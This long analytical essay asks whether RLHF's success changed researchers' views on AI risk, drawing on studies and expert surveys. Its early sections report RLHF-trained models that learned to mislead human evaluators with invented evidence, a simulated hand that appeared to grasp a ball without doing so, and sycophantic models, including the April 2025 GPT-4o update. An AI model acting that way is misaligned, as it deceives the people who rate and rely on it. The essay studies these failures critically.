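In the experiment by Gao and colleagues, the gold model is right by definition, so the experiment shows that over-optimisation occurs even when raters never make a mistake. Better reward models can postpone it. An engineer who reads the paper for practical advice will learn how to choose a reward model and when to stop training. She may overlook its brief remarks on the founders' concerns, which cite arguments that misaligned systems more powerful than today's could cause a catastrophe.

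Gao and colleagues noted that their experiment left out one kind of error, the gap between what raters choose and what people really want. Their example, from the 2017 work on human feedback, was a simulated robotic hand that was supposed to learn to grasp a ball but instead learned to make it look to the rater as though it was grasping it. A larger reward model would not have fixed this, because it would only have predicted the rater's mistaken approval more accurately.

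### Raters who approve wrong answers

Wen and colleagues studied this second kind of error in two experiments. Their programming experiment used two easy tests as the reward, and a critic could object that no careful developer would use such a crude signal. Their experiment on answering questions is harder to dismiss. They gave a model with 7 billion parameters a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), a question and two possible answers, and the model had to choose one and argue for it.

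The researchers trained the model against two reward models in turn. One was trained on the judgments of people who assessed similar arguments with no time limit, and the other on votes by Arena users. Afterwards, 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They didn't know whether an argument came from the model before or after RLHF, and they earned twice as much for a correct decision.

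| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after RLHF | Wrong answers approved, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements without a time limit | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | Rose by 18.3 points |

The model's answers were hardly more accurate after RLHF in any of the three cases. In the first, the evaluators did worse than chance and were confident in many of their mistakes. The model had learned to select or invent supporting evidence and to make consistent arguments for false conclusions. After RLHF, the model also wrote programs that were harder to read and contained fewer of the errors people usually look for.

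The models in this study became misleading without anyone intending it, unlike in earlier work, where researchers caused the deception on purpose. A method that looks for signs of deception in a model's internal activity had been almost perfect at spotting a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did no better than chance on the models that had become misleading through ordinary RLHF rewards.

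The experiment's weak point is its three-minute time limit. A passage of that length takes most people at least ten minutes to read, so the evaluators could not check the arguments properly. A company could fix this by paying for more time. Wen and colleagues needed known answers to count the errors, so they had to use questions that somebody could work out. The time limit therefore stands in for questions too hard for raters to check. The experiment shows that when raters can't check the work, ordinary RLHF can make a model more persuasive without making it more accurate. Claim 2 also requires that there will be important work that people can't check even with plenty of time, and no experiment on reading comprehension can establish that.

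The study is also weak evidence that the failures of RLHF are persuading outsiders, because several of its authors worked at Anthropic and they cite Christiano for the worry that people may wrongly believe they are in control. Gao and colleagues worked at OpenAI. Much of the best evidence for claim 2 comes from laboratories where people already took that claim seriously.

### Sycophancy

Any user can encounter sycophancy, and InstructGPT already showed something like it. When Ouyang and colleagues asked the model why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories, including that a sock might help the brain come out of its altered state. They thought this happened because the training data contained few questions with false premises. If so, it would be easy to fix.

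In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five AI assistants on four kinds of writing task and found sycophancy in all five. In existing data on human preferences, people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes rated a well-written sycophantic answer above a correct one, and optimising answers against a reward model sometimes made them less truthful. Sharma and colleagues concluded that human preferences were probably part of the cause of sycophancy.

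If they are right, we should expect RLHF to produce sycophancy when it works as designed. The reward model correctly learns that people like to hear that they are right, and more data of the same kind would only reinforce this. A developer could still tell raters to check the facts and mark down flattery, but that should help only where raters are able to check.

In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy in 13 versions of openly available models from five families, including versions from before, during and after post-training. They found two kinds of sycophancy with different origins. One kind, dropping a correct answer when the user objects, was largely absent from models with only initial training and present in every model with any post-training. When the user's objection named an alternative answer,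 most of the post-trained models gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones.

This supports the view that post-training makes models give in to users. Preference data may not be the only cause, because post-training begins with imitation of example answers, and the behaviour was present in every version after the initial training. Yao and colleagues also note that earlier studies had found some sycophancy in models before any post-training. This is to be expected, because people flatter each other in the text that models learn from.

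In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) identified five ways researchers measure sycophancy, and objected that the research does not examine how people perceive the answers. A model that changes its answer when a user objects might be flattering her, or it might be treating her objection as evidence. If the user is a doctor correcting a statement about her own patient, changing the answer is often sensible. These studies therefore measure how often models agree with users, and how much of that agreement is sycophancy depends on what a reasonable assistant would have done.

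### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The clearest case in a commercial product is the GPT-4o update that Lambert cites as an example of misalignment. In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version praised users' ideas extravagantly, endorsed their doubts and encouraged their anger. Users complained and posted examples online, and OpenAI restored the previous version within days.

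In a post in early May, OpenAI explained that it had made several changes at once, including adding a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It acknowledged that users' ratings can favour agreeable answers.

The warning signs before the release were weak. The new version did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results than to the testers' impressions, and later said this had been the wrong decision.

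As in the laboratory experiments by Wen and colleagues, users' approval rose while the quality of the answers fell. The cause was a preference for agreement of the kind Sharma and colleagues had described eighteen months earlier. OpenAI nevertheless treated the episode as a fault in a product and in its release procedure. It promised to test for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release. It did not present the episode as an early case of AI exceeding people's ability to judge it, although people at the company had warned of that problem for years.

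There is a good argument for OpenAI's interpretation. People were clearly able to judge this behaviour, since the expert testers noticed that something was wrong and the public did too within a few days, but OpenAI had used the wrong judgements. That makes the episode an example of claim 1, that it is hard to specify a goal, and of a problem that better RLHF could solve.

The argument for the founders' interpretation is about the users who pressed the button. A user who had just been told by ChatGPT that he was a prophet was badly placed to rate the answer, and more time to think might not have helped him. His approval was worthless as a measure of quality, for a reason unrelated to technical difficulty. Other people could see this because they were reading his conversation from outside. They would find it harder to notice a model that flattered nearly everyone a little, or that was slightly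 too encouraging about business plans that would take years to fail.

OpenAI's later remedy fits its own interpretation. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), a study of sycophancy in 106 language models, cites a document reporting that OpenAI withdrew the update and used a reward signal in post-training aimed specifically at sycophancy. Such a signal can work only if the person or system assigning the reward can recognise sycophancy. That was easy in April 2025 because the flattery was crude.

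## Surveys of machine-learning researchers, 2016 to 2026

By late 2023 millions of people had used a chatbot trained with RLHF, and researchers had published evidence of over-optimisation and sycophancy. Surveys can help establish whether opinions about advanced AI changed over the same period. They are better evidence of belief than papers in one respect, because respondents answer direct questions and don't have to satisfy reviewers.

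The most useful series comes from AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, California, which surveyed researchers who had published at leading machine-learning venues in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. According to the *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), almost all its questions were identical to those of 2016 and 2022. ChatGPT was released at the end of November 2022, after that year's survey closed in early August and before the next one in October 2023. If RLHF's popular success changed many researchers' minds, their answers should differ between those two surveys.

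### What the questions measure

AI Impacts shows some respondents a summary of an argument by Stuart Russell. Christiano and colleagues cited Russell's article on supersmart robots in 2017. Russell argues that the objective we give a system may not match human values, which are very hard to pin down, and that any sufficiently capable system will try to keep itself running and acquire resources, because both help it complete its task. He says a system that optimises only some of what people care about will often push the rest to extremes, so that "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Respondents then rate how important this problem is, how hard it is, and how valuable it is to work on today compared with other problems in AI.

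Russell's argument combines claim 1 with a reason to believe claim 3. A researcher who has only seen a program exploit a badly written score could call the problem very important based on claim 1. The question about the value of working on the problem today is closest to claim 4.

AI Impacts also asks how much society should prioritise AI safety research compared with now. It defines this as research aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI, beyond what improving capabilities already achieves. Its examples include work on long-term existential risks, but also formal verification and policy research on the public benefits of AI. An answer of "more" is therefore a weak form of claim 4, and a respondent could give it without having considered claims 2 and 3.

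The questions about claim 3 concern high-level machine intelligence, which AI Impacts defines as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In every round up to 2023, respondents estimated the chance that its long-run effect would be "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Since 2022 AI Impacts has also asked directly about the chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment.

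No survey question covers claim 2 alone. One version of the extinction question specifies that the cause is people's inability to control advanced AI, which combines claims 2 and 3. In 2023 AI Impacts asked whether users of typical leading systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choices, and 61% of respondents gave this a chance of 40% or less. But people may still be able to check the work of a system that can't explain itself, and there are no earlier answers to compare with these. The lack of a separate question is a serious gap because the success of RLHF bears more directly on claim 2 than on any of the others.

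The 2016 figures below come from AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), and most of the 2022 figures come from its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) gives the 2023 results and several comparisons across years. An earlier version (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) has more detail on extinction. The Hungarian news site Portfolio reported the December 2024 round, which AI Impacts published in September 2026. A dash marks a missing figure.

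| Answer | Claim | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell's problem is at least moderately important | 1, 3 | About two-thirds | 82% | – | – |
| It is very important or among the most important | 1, 3 | – | 58% | 54% | – |
| It is harder than other problems in AI | 1, 3 | – | 57% | 57% | – |
| It is at least as valuable to work on today | 4 | About a third | 60% | – | – |
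| Safety research deserves higher priority | 4 | 49% | 68% | 70% | 72% |
| Extremely bad outcome: median (mean) | 3 | 5% (9%) | 5% (14%) | 5% (9%) | – |
| Extinction or disempowerment: median (mean) | 3 | Not asked | 5% (15.7%) | 5% (16.2%) | 10% (18.3%) |
| The same, through loss of control: median (mean) | 2, 3 | Not asked | 10% (20.5%) | 10% (19.4%) | – |
| Year by which high-level machine intelligence is as likely as not | None | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 | 2042 |

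### Most of the rise came before ChatGPT

Support for giving safety research a higher priority rose by 21 percentage points between 2016 and 2023, and 19 of those points came before ChatGPT was released. The earlier rise was entirely in the strongest answer, "much more", which went from 14% in 2016 to 33% in 2022. The share choosing "more" was 35% in both years.

Opinions of Russell's problem changed in the same direction. In 2016 about a third of respondents thought it at least as valuable to work on as other problems in AI. By 2022 60% did, a large move towards claim 4. Even so, 40% of respondents in 2022 rated it less valuable than other problems, while 27% rated it more valuable.

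The founders published their main papers on RLHF between these two rounds, and Ouyang and colleagues published theirs a few months before the second. A defender of the acceptance view could point to this timing, and some respondents had surely read the papers. But RLHF was then a specialist's technique, and most authors at NeurIPS and ICML, the two conferences surveyed in both years, worked on other things. It would be odd if RLHF had persuaded many researchers before most of the field had heard of it, and very few afterwards.

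Some of the rise may have come from newcomers who were already concerned, rather than from established researchers changing their minds, because the rounds sampled different people and the field was growing quickly. In 2023 the median respondent had worked in their main area of AI for five years, so at least half had started there after the 2016 survey. Grace and colleagues found in 2023 that seniority made little difference to estimates of an extremely bad outcome, which is some evidence against this explanation. However, they don't report the same comparison for the priority of safety research, where the rise took place.

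Researchers' estimates may also have varied more between 2016 and 2022 than the surveys from those two years suggest. Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed NeurIPS and ICML authors in 2019 and found a median probability of 2% for an extremely bad outcome, compared with 5% in the rounds before and after. AI Impacts cautions that the 2019 question was similar but not identical, and small changes in wording can change answers substantially.

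### What changed once everyone had seen a chatbot

Between 2022 and 2023, the year by which researchers gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance of arriving moved from 2060 to 2047, after moving by only one year in the previous six. They also brought forward their forecasts for 21 of 32 specific tasks. But the share who wanted safety research to have higher priority rose by two percentage points, and the share who called Russell's problem very important or among the most important in the field fell from 58% to 54%. The share choosing "among the most important" fell from 21% to 13%. As in 2022, respondents did not generally think the problem more valuable to work on than other problems.

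This is close to what the decoupling view predicts. Someone who accepts claims 2 and 3 should think the work more urgent on learning that powerful AI may arrive thirteen years sooner. The respondents changed their minds about what AI would be able to do, but not much about what people should do about it. Their answers hardly changed even though, in the months between the rounds, two open letters on the risks of AI were widely publicised and several countries made their first serious moves towards regulation, both of which should have increased concern.

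The flat averages could hide two opposing changes. A researcher who tried ChatGPT might have concluded that advanced AI was nearer, which makes safety research more urgent, but also that making AI behave was easier than she had thought, which makes it less urgent. If many researchers had reasoned this way, we would expect fewer to call Russell's problem hard. But the share who thought it harder than other problems was 57% in both years. Within that share, "much harder" fell from 26% to 21% and "harder" rose from 31% to 36%, so researchers may have been slightly reassured, but not enough to offset a large increase in worry.

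The question on priorities asks for a comparison with the present. Suppose a researcher in 2022 wanted spending on safety to double. If it had doubled by 2023 and she still answered "more", her answer would not show that the amount she wanted had risen. Safety research was attracting more attention by 2023, so the two-point rise probably understates the change in how much of it researchers wanted. The question about Russell's problem has a related weakness, because it compares that problem with the rest of AI, which language models had just made much more exciting.

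The surveys also give a hint about the credibility route, the possibility that the founders' practical success might have made others more willing to listen to their warnings. AI Impacts asked to what extent people's concerns about future risks are due to misunderstandings of AI research. In 2022, 59% answered "almost entirely" or "to a large extent", compared with 55% in 2023. If respondents were thinking of the researchers behind ChatGPT, its success had earned those researchers little extra trust. But respondents may well have been thinking of the general public, which is how Grace and colleagues interpret the answers.

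### A fall in concern, and how far to trust it

One number moved clearly against the acceptance view. In 2022, 48% of 559 respondents gave an extremely bad outcome a chance of at least 10%. In 2023, 38% of 2,704 did. To judge whether such a difference could be luck, we need its standard error, which is the typical amount by which it would vary if we drew new samples of the same size from the same populations. For two shares p₁ and p₂, from samples of n₁ and n₂ people, it is

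√( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

With these figures,

√( 0.48 × 0.52 / 559 + 0.38 × 0.62 / 2,704 ) ≈ √( 0.000447 + 0.000087 ) ≈ 0.023

or 2.3 percentage points. The fall of 10 points is more than four times as large, so luck in sampling is a poor explanation. A conventional 95% interval puts the true fall between about 5.5 and 14.5 points. But the formula assumes that both surveys sampled the same kind of people in the same way, and they did not quite do so.

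In 2023 AI Impacts invited authors from six venues instead of two. About 58% of that year's participants had published at NeurIPS or ICML. If 48% of that group had given at least a 10% chance, as their predecessors did, the share among the other participants would have had to be only 24% for the total to fall to 38%. Grace and colleagues found that the NeurIPS and ICML authors held opinions very similar to those of the full sample, so the wider choice of venues is unlikely to explain most of the fall.

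Unfinished surveys could matter more. Only 73% of the people who began the 2022 survey finished it, compared with 95% in 2023, and about a quarter of the 2022 respondents never answered this question. If they were half as likely as the others to give a chance of 10% or more, the 2022 share among all respondents would have been about 42%, and the fall would have been only 4 points. There's no particular reason to think the people who didn't answer were that much less worried about AI, but we can't rule it out.

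The strongest reason for doubt is that answers about extinction itself barely changed. The mean estimate for extinction or disempowerment was 15.7% in 2022 and 16.2% in 2023, and the median was 5% both times. Only 149 people answered that version of the question in 2022, and the standard error of the difference in means is about 1.9 points, so a small change could have gone undetected. But a fall of about five points, like the one in the mean for an extremely bad outcome, would probably have been visible. Answers to the version about loss of control were nearly flat too.

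So the answers to two questions about much the same outcome show different trends. Neither trend shows researchers becoming more worried in the year when RLHF became famous, but the first is not enough to conclude that they became less worried.

The surveys provide little evidence about small changes. By the same formula, the rise in support for safety research before ChatGPT, from 49% of 167 people to 68% of 263, has a standard error of 4.8 points, so it is almost certainly real. The change from 68% to 70% in 2023 has a standard error of 3.1 points, so the true change could be anything from a fall of 4 points to a rise of 8. A modest effect of RLHF on beliefs could easily fit within that range.

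### The December 2024 round

In the 2024 round, the median estimate for extinction or disempowerment doubled from 5% to 10%, but this came from a small shift in opinion. People asked for a probability tend to answer in round numbers, and many choose 5% or 10%. In 2023, 47% of those who answered this version of the question gave at least 10%, so an increase of a few percentage points in that share was enough to move the median to 10%.

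The averages across all three versions of the question are more informative. Portfolio reports a mean of 18.2% in 2024, with 51% of respondents giving at least 10%. Weighting the three 2023 versions by number of respondents gives a mean of about 16.6%, with about 47% giving at least 10%. Concern about claim 3 therefore seems to have risen slightly by the end of 2024, though a different mix of versions could account for some of the difference.

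The respondents' estimates remained far apart. Hanania notes in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of them were at or below 1% and another quarter at or above 25%, and concludes that the field can't agree on anything. For the acceptance view, this spread matters as much as the average. Two years after ChatGPT, the top and bottom quarters of estimates still differed by a factor of 25 or more, even though the researchers had all seen the same technique succeed.

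Support for claim 4 changed even less. The share in favor of giving safety research a higher priority rose from 70% to 72%, while the forecast for high-level machine intelligence came forward another five years, to 2042. AI Impacts also asked what pace of progress would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. In 2024, 34% chose a slower pace than the current one, compared with 35% in 2023. The share choosing "much slower" rose from 5% to 9%, so views hardened somewhat among people who already wanted to slow down.

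Respondents continued to worry most about risks that have little to do with claims 2 and 3. In 2024, 83% thought that AI spreading false information, for example through deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern. For two scenarios about powerful AI with the wrong goals, the figures were 46% and 43%. Researchers who want more safety research may well have risks like false information in mind.

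AI Impacts published these results in September 2026, but respondents answered before the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 and all the incidents of 2026. The survey therefore cannot show whether the GPT-4o update, RLHF's most public failure, persuaded anyone to accept alignment concerns.

### Who answers

Of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted, 17% responded in 2022, 15% in 2023 and 10% in 2024. Because so few responded, those already worried about AI could be overrepresented. Several of the researchers who run the surveys have ties to the AI safety community. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* disputes the 2023 figures.

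Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, responds to such criticism in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and the organisers paid people to take part so that those with no special interest would reply. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had been particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. When Grace looked only at people who had given the subject little or very little thought, their median estimate for extinction or disempowerment was still 5%, so that figure can't have come from worried enthusiasts.

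Grace's reply defends the survey well, but it also suggests that the answers may be shallow. If people who can hardly remember thinking about smarter-than-human machines give the same median as everyone else, an answer of 5% is little evidence of whether someone has understood claim 3, let alone accepted it. In research by Ezra Karger and colleagues, college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the researchers asked. AI researchers' estimates are probably steadier than that. In 2023, respondents who had thought more about the risks gave higher estimates, but we can't tell whether thinking about the risks raised their estimates or they thought more because they were already worried.

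For the history of RLHF, changes between survey rounds matter more than the results of any single round. If the same kinds of people are over-represented each time and the question stays the same, the bias largely cancels when we subtract one year's result from another's. This works reasonably well for 2022 and 2023, but less well for 2024, when the response rate dropped by a third and opinion changed by only a few points.

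Portfolio reports that the survey probably underrepresents researchers at frontier AI companies, because these companies publish less and less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its names. This matters for the acceptance view because these researchers have the most experience of RLHF and are the most likely to work beside someone who takes claim 2 seriously. If RLHF spread its founders' beliefs through personal contact, it would have done so mainly inside those companies, and the surveys would have missed most of the effect. Adding these researchers to the sample would not settle whether this happened, though, since some of them were worried before RLHF succeeded.

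### Other surveys

RLHF changed the daily work of language-processing researchers more than that of most others in AI. Michael and colleagues surveyed these researchers in 2022, before ChatGPT. According to Grace and colleagues, 36% agreed that decisions made by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Only 327 of the 6,323 researchers in the target population answered. The survey would be a useful baseline if someone asked the same researchers again. However, the question covered any catastrophe caused by AI decisions, so a respondent who feared that an army would hand its missiles to unreliable software could agree without accepting claim 2.

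In Severin Field's survey of 111 AI experts, published in 2025, 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals will tend to seek some of the same things, such as resources and their own survival. This idea is the second half of Russell's argument, which most respondents to AI Impacts call important when they read it in plain words. It seems unlikely that most experts absorbed the literature on AI risk along with reinforcement learning from human feedback if they have not come across one of that literature's best-known terms, though people can accept an idea without knowing its name.

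AI Impacts gives respondents a short summary of Russell's reasoning. In 2022, before most of them had any experience of RLHF, 82% judged that it pointed to an at least moderately important problem. A plain statement of the problem was enough to get agreement that it matters, though we don't know how many would have agreed anyway, because AI Impacts did not ask for their opinion before they read the summary. Agreeing that the problem was important also committed them to nothing, and far fewer said that it was more valuable to work on than other problems.

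Surveys find much less concern about extinction when they ask open-ended questions. Portfolio mentions a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main worry. This is evidently the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, which had a response rate of 4% according to AI Impacts. The result is compatible with the higher figures from AI Impacts, since a person can think there is a 10% chance of disaster and still worry more about something happening now. Such a person may accept claim 3 but not claim 4.

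More recent surveys have found greater alarm, but they covered different people or used different questions. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on a late-2025 Delphi study of 272 international AI experts, in which participants answered the same questions over several rounds. The experts thought that if society kept handling AI the same way, 18 of 24 risks each had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. A financial loss of more than $100 billion counted as catastrophic, which is far less severe than anything the founders meant by claim 3. The risks the experts ranked as most severe included competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, and false information, so a high rating does not imply agreement with claim 2.

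Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. In the 2024 round of AI Impacts' survey, only about a third preferred slower progress. If the two groups are roughly comparable, opinion has changed considerably in two years. RLHF was already standard by late 2023, so a change this late would suggest newer causes, such as more capable AI agents or the year's incidents.

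### The question the surveys leave out

None of these surveys appears to have included a question about whether RLHF changed researchers' views of advanced AI, or even whether they use it. We therefore can't compare researchers who use RLHF with similar researchers who never have.

AI Impacts asks respondents which area of AI they have worked in longest and has released the anonymised answers, so someone could check whether opinion moved differently in the fields closest to RLHF. The results would be imprecise. The question about safety research received 263 answers in 2022 and 1,329 in 2023, with support at about 70%. If half the respondents in each year had been users of RLHF, the standard error of the difference between users' and non-users' change in support would be roughly 6 points. Users' support would have had to rise by about 12 points more than non-users' before we could confidently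 distinguish the difference from chance.

Surveying the same people repeatedly would give a more precise answer, because each person's later opinion could be compared with their earlier one. AI Impacts did something like this in 2022, when it contacted everyone who had completed its 2016 survey or the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues. Following up with those researchers and asking whether and when they began to use RLHF would be more useful than another large survey of new respondents. The follow-up would still need to ask those who had changed their minds why they did.

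## What researchers say changed their minds

Researchers who have become worried about advanced AI often explain why in interviews, blog posts and resignation letters. If RLHF's success had persuaded many of them, we would expect some to mention it. The best-known accounts are mostly about what language models could do, and two of them concern models trained without RLHF.

### The models that alarmed Hinton and Bengio

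Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun for work on neural networks, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He told The New York Times that he used to think AI smarter than people was at least 30 to 50 years away, but no longer thought so. Among other things, he had been impressed that PaLM, a Google language model from 2022, could explain why a joke was funny.

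Hinton also argued that digital models can share knowledge far faster than people can. Many copies of a model can each study different data and then pool what they have learned by sharing the changes to their parameters, while people can only talk or write. He had spent decades hoping to improve neural networks by making them more like the brain, and he came to suspect that the networks already had a better way of learning than the brain does.

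Google had trained PaLM only to predict text, so the joke test is evidence about capability, not about RLHF. In October 2026, Hinton said RLHF had made the public release of chatbots possible and given OpenAI a huge advantage over Google, according to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's “dangerous moment”*. But in an earlier interview he compared it to painting a rusty car to sell it. He came to accept claims 3 and 4 while thinking poorly of RLHF as a safety measure.

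Bengio described his change of mind in 2023. He had read *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell's book on the control of AI, a few years earlier but carried on with his research much as before. In the months after ChatGPT appeared, he cut his estimate of the time to human-level AI from decades or longer to five to 20 years. He thought about what this might mean for his grandson. He suspected he had resisted the argument earlier because he wanted to feel good about his work.

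Bengio's case is harder to classify because OpenAI had trained ChatGPT with RLHF. The technique may have helped change his mind by making the model's abilities obvious to anyone who typed a question. If so, RLHF influenced his beliefs whether or not he knew how OpenAI had trained the model or what its developers feared.

The brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris, by contrast, reacted to the capabilities of GPT-3, which had no RLHF and which few people outside the field had used. They were running a start-up when it came out in 2020, and they "dropped everything to work on AI risk", according to Shapira in *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*. Shapira also dates their concern to 2016, so GPT-3 may have led them to work full-time on a worry they already had.

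### Academics who moved into alignment

Hinton and Bengio were already famous when they began to speak about AI risk, and neither needed a new job. Younger academics who changed their research had more to lose, and their reasons were more varied.

Samuel Bowman ran a language-processing group at New York University. In 2021 he warned colleagues against underclaiming, by which he meant citing the failures of old models as if newer ones still had them. He thought it left the field badly prepared for systems that might soon be much more powerful. In 2022 he started an alignment group at the university, urged other language-processing researchers to take safety concerns seriously, and began working with Anthropic. His public case relied heavily on how fast language models were improving.

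Jacob Steinhardt of the University of California, Berkeley, was worried well before RLHF worked, although he is sometimes grouped with Bowman. He co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in 2016. In essays from 2022 he argued that machine-learning systems gain qualitatively new abilities as they grow, so engineers who extrapolate only from present systems will miss some of the risks. He later used RLHF to illustrate this concern. If training rewards a model for pleasing human raters, a model that becomes able to deceive them has an incentive to do so.

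Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin known for his work on quantum computing, had followed the alignment debate for years without joining it. He wanted experiments or mathematics to work from and saw too little of either. In 2022 he accepted OpenAI's invitation to spend a year on the theory of AI safety. One of his projects was a way to hide a statistical signal in a model's text so that people could later detect that a machine had written it.

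Aaronson took up the work without becoming very worried. In March 2023 he estimated about a 2% chance that the current race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction. His move is evidence that an invitation and a suitable problem can bring an able researcher into the field, and it shows that we can't infer from a person's job how likely he thinks a catastrophe is.

The founders' practical success doesn't seem to have made most academics much more willing to consider their argument. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* quotes David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, as saying that until quite recently most academics thought alignment "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of language models at Harvard, compared the suspicion to how people feel about someone recruiting for a religion. By then, RLHF had been standard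 for several years. Saphra says that safety is now very popular with students, and applications to MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to alignment with mentors, have increased about twentyfold in three years. Transformer attributes this growing interest to the idea of transformative AI becoming more mainstream.

### What an hour of argument can do

These accounts come from people with unusual stories, but Vael Gates interviewed 97 ordinary researchers in February and March 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. Gates chose 92 of them from those who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML the previous year, and others recommended the remaining five. About two-thirds worked only in universities, and 38 were doctoral students. According to Gates's *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, participants received an unexpected email, agreed to take part for payment, and talked for 40 to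 60 minutes on Zoom.

Gates first asked the researchers when, if ever, AI might be able to replace all human workers. The next question was about an imaginary AI chief executive whose owner tells it to maximise profit without exploiting people, running out of money or causing side effects. Nobody knows how to put all that into mathematics. Gates asked what the researchers thought of the argument that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimise exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. Gates also asked about the argument that such systems will have an incentive to stop people from switching them off.

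Of the 95 people who responded to the first argument, 55 called it valid at some point and 58 called it invalid at some point, so at least 18 did both within the hour. Many of them had no settled opinion to change, which is one reason to be careful with later statements about what changed their minds.

The objections were more definite. Some researchers thought the normal course of AI development would solve the problem, or that tests would reveal it before anyone released a dangerous system. Others said that people also fail to do what others want, that alignment need not be perfect, or that nobody would design an objective so badly. Seventeen researchers were more worried about people misusing AI. The objection about testing conflicts most directly with claim 2.

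Gates contacted 86 of the researchers interviewed again five or six months later, and 82 replied. *Predicting research interest in AI alignment* reports that 51% said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. None of that 15% had shown interest in alignment research during the interview.

A stranger's argument apparently affected about half of the researchers who replied, and the follow-up ended before ChatGPT appeared. The figure probably overstates the effect, because the researchers were answering the person who had paid and interviewed them, and Gates had no comparison group. The question also didn't ask which way the conversation had affected them, so someone who left more convinced that the worry was silly could have answered yes.

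The interviews suggest how capability and argument work together. Gates found that believing general AI would arrive was close to a prerequisite for worrying about it. Bengio's history fits this finding. Russell's argument had been available to Bengio for years, but it became urgent to him only when a model convinced him that the systems Russell described might arrive soon.

Gates also found that more than 60% of researchers in reinforcement learning called the first argument valid at some point, compared with less than half of those in language processing. People who train agents on rewards have seen them exploit badly chosen rewards, which might make the argument easier to believe. Gates warns that the results by field were chaotic and the groups were small. If the difference is real, however, it predates the wide use of RLHF in language processing.

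Researchers who didn't want to work on alignment often said they would need to see examples of the problem in current systems. Those who were open to it wanted specific research questions close to their existing skills. Christiano had hoped RLHF would provide both. Researchers wanted these things in 2022, so we can ask whether anyone later reported that RLHF had provided them.

### The missing convert

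The best evidence for the acceptance view would be a researcher who took up RLHF for ordinary reasons, doubted claims 2 to 4, and later said the technique had changed her mind. Some people come close to fitting this description.

John Schulman developed the reinforcement-learning algorithm that Ouyang and colleagues used, helped lead the work on ChatGPT, and co-wrote the study of over-optimisation with Gao and Hilton. In August 2024 he left OpenAI for Anthropic, saying he wanted to concentrate on alignment, and about six months later he left Anthropic for a start-up. But he had already co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, so his interest in alignment predated the success of reinforcement learning from human feedback.

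Nathan Lambert is a better test because he came to RLHF after ChatGPT and has since spent years on it. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (Lambert, 2026), he writes that more people were bound to take safety seriously as AI became more powerful. He attributes the higher stakes of 2026 to an incident involving OpenAI's agents and to the company's mathematical result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. He criticizes how the concern spread, with "moderate probabilities of mass extinction" reaching the public ahead of other views. He does not credit RLHF with changing anyone's mind, including his own.

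The table below sorts the accounts by the main cause each person gives.

| Person | Main cause named | Connection with RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Hinton | Capability, and an argument about digital learning | PaLM had none |
| Bengio | Capability | OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT |
| The Harris brothers | Capability | GPT-3 had none |
| Bowman | Capability | Part of the progress in language models |
| Aaronson | An invitation and a problem he could work on | His host company had helped develop it |
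| Many of Gates's interviewees | A conversation | None |

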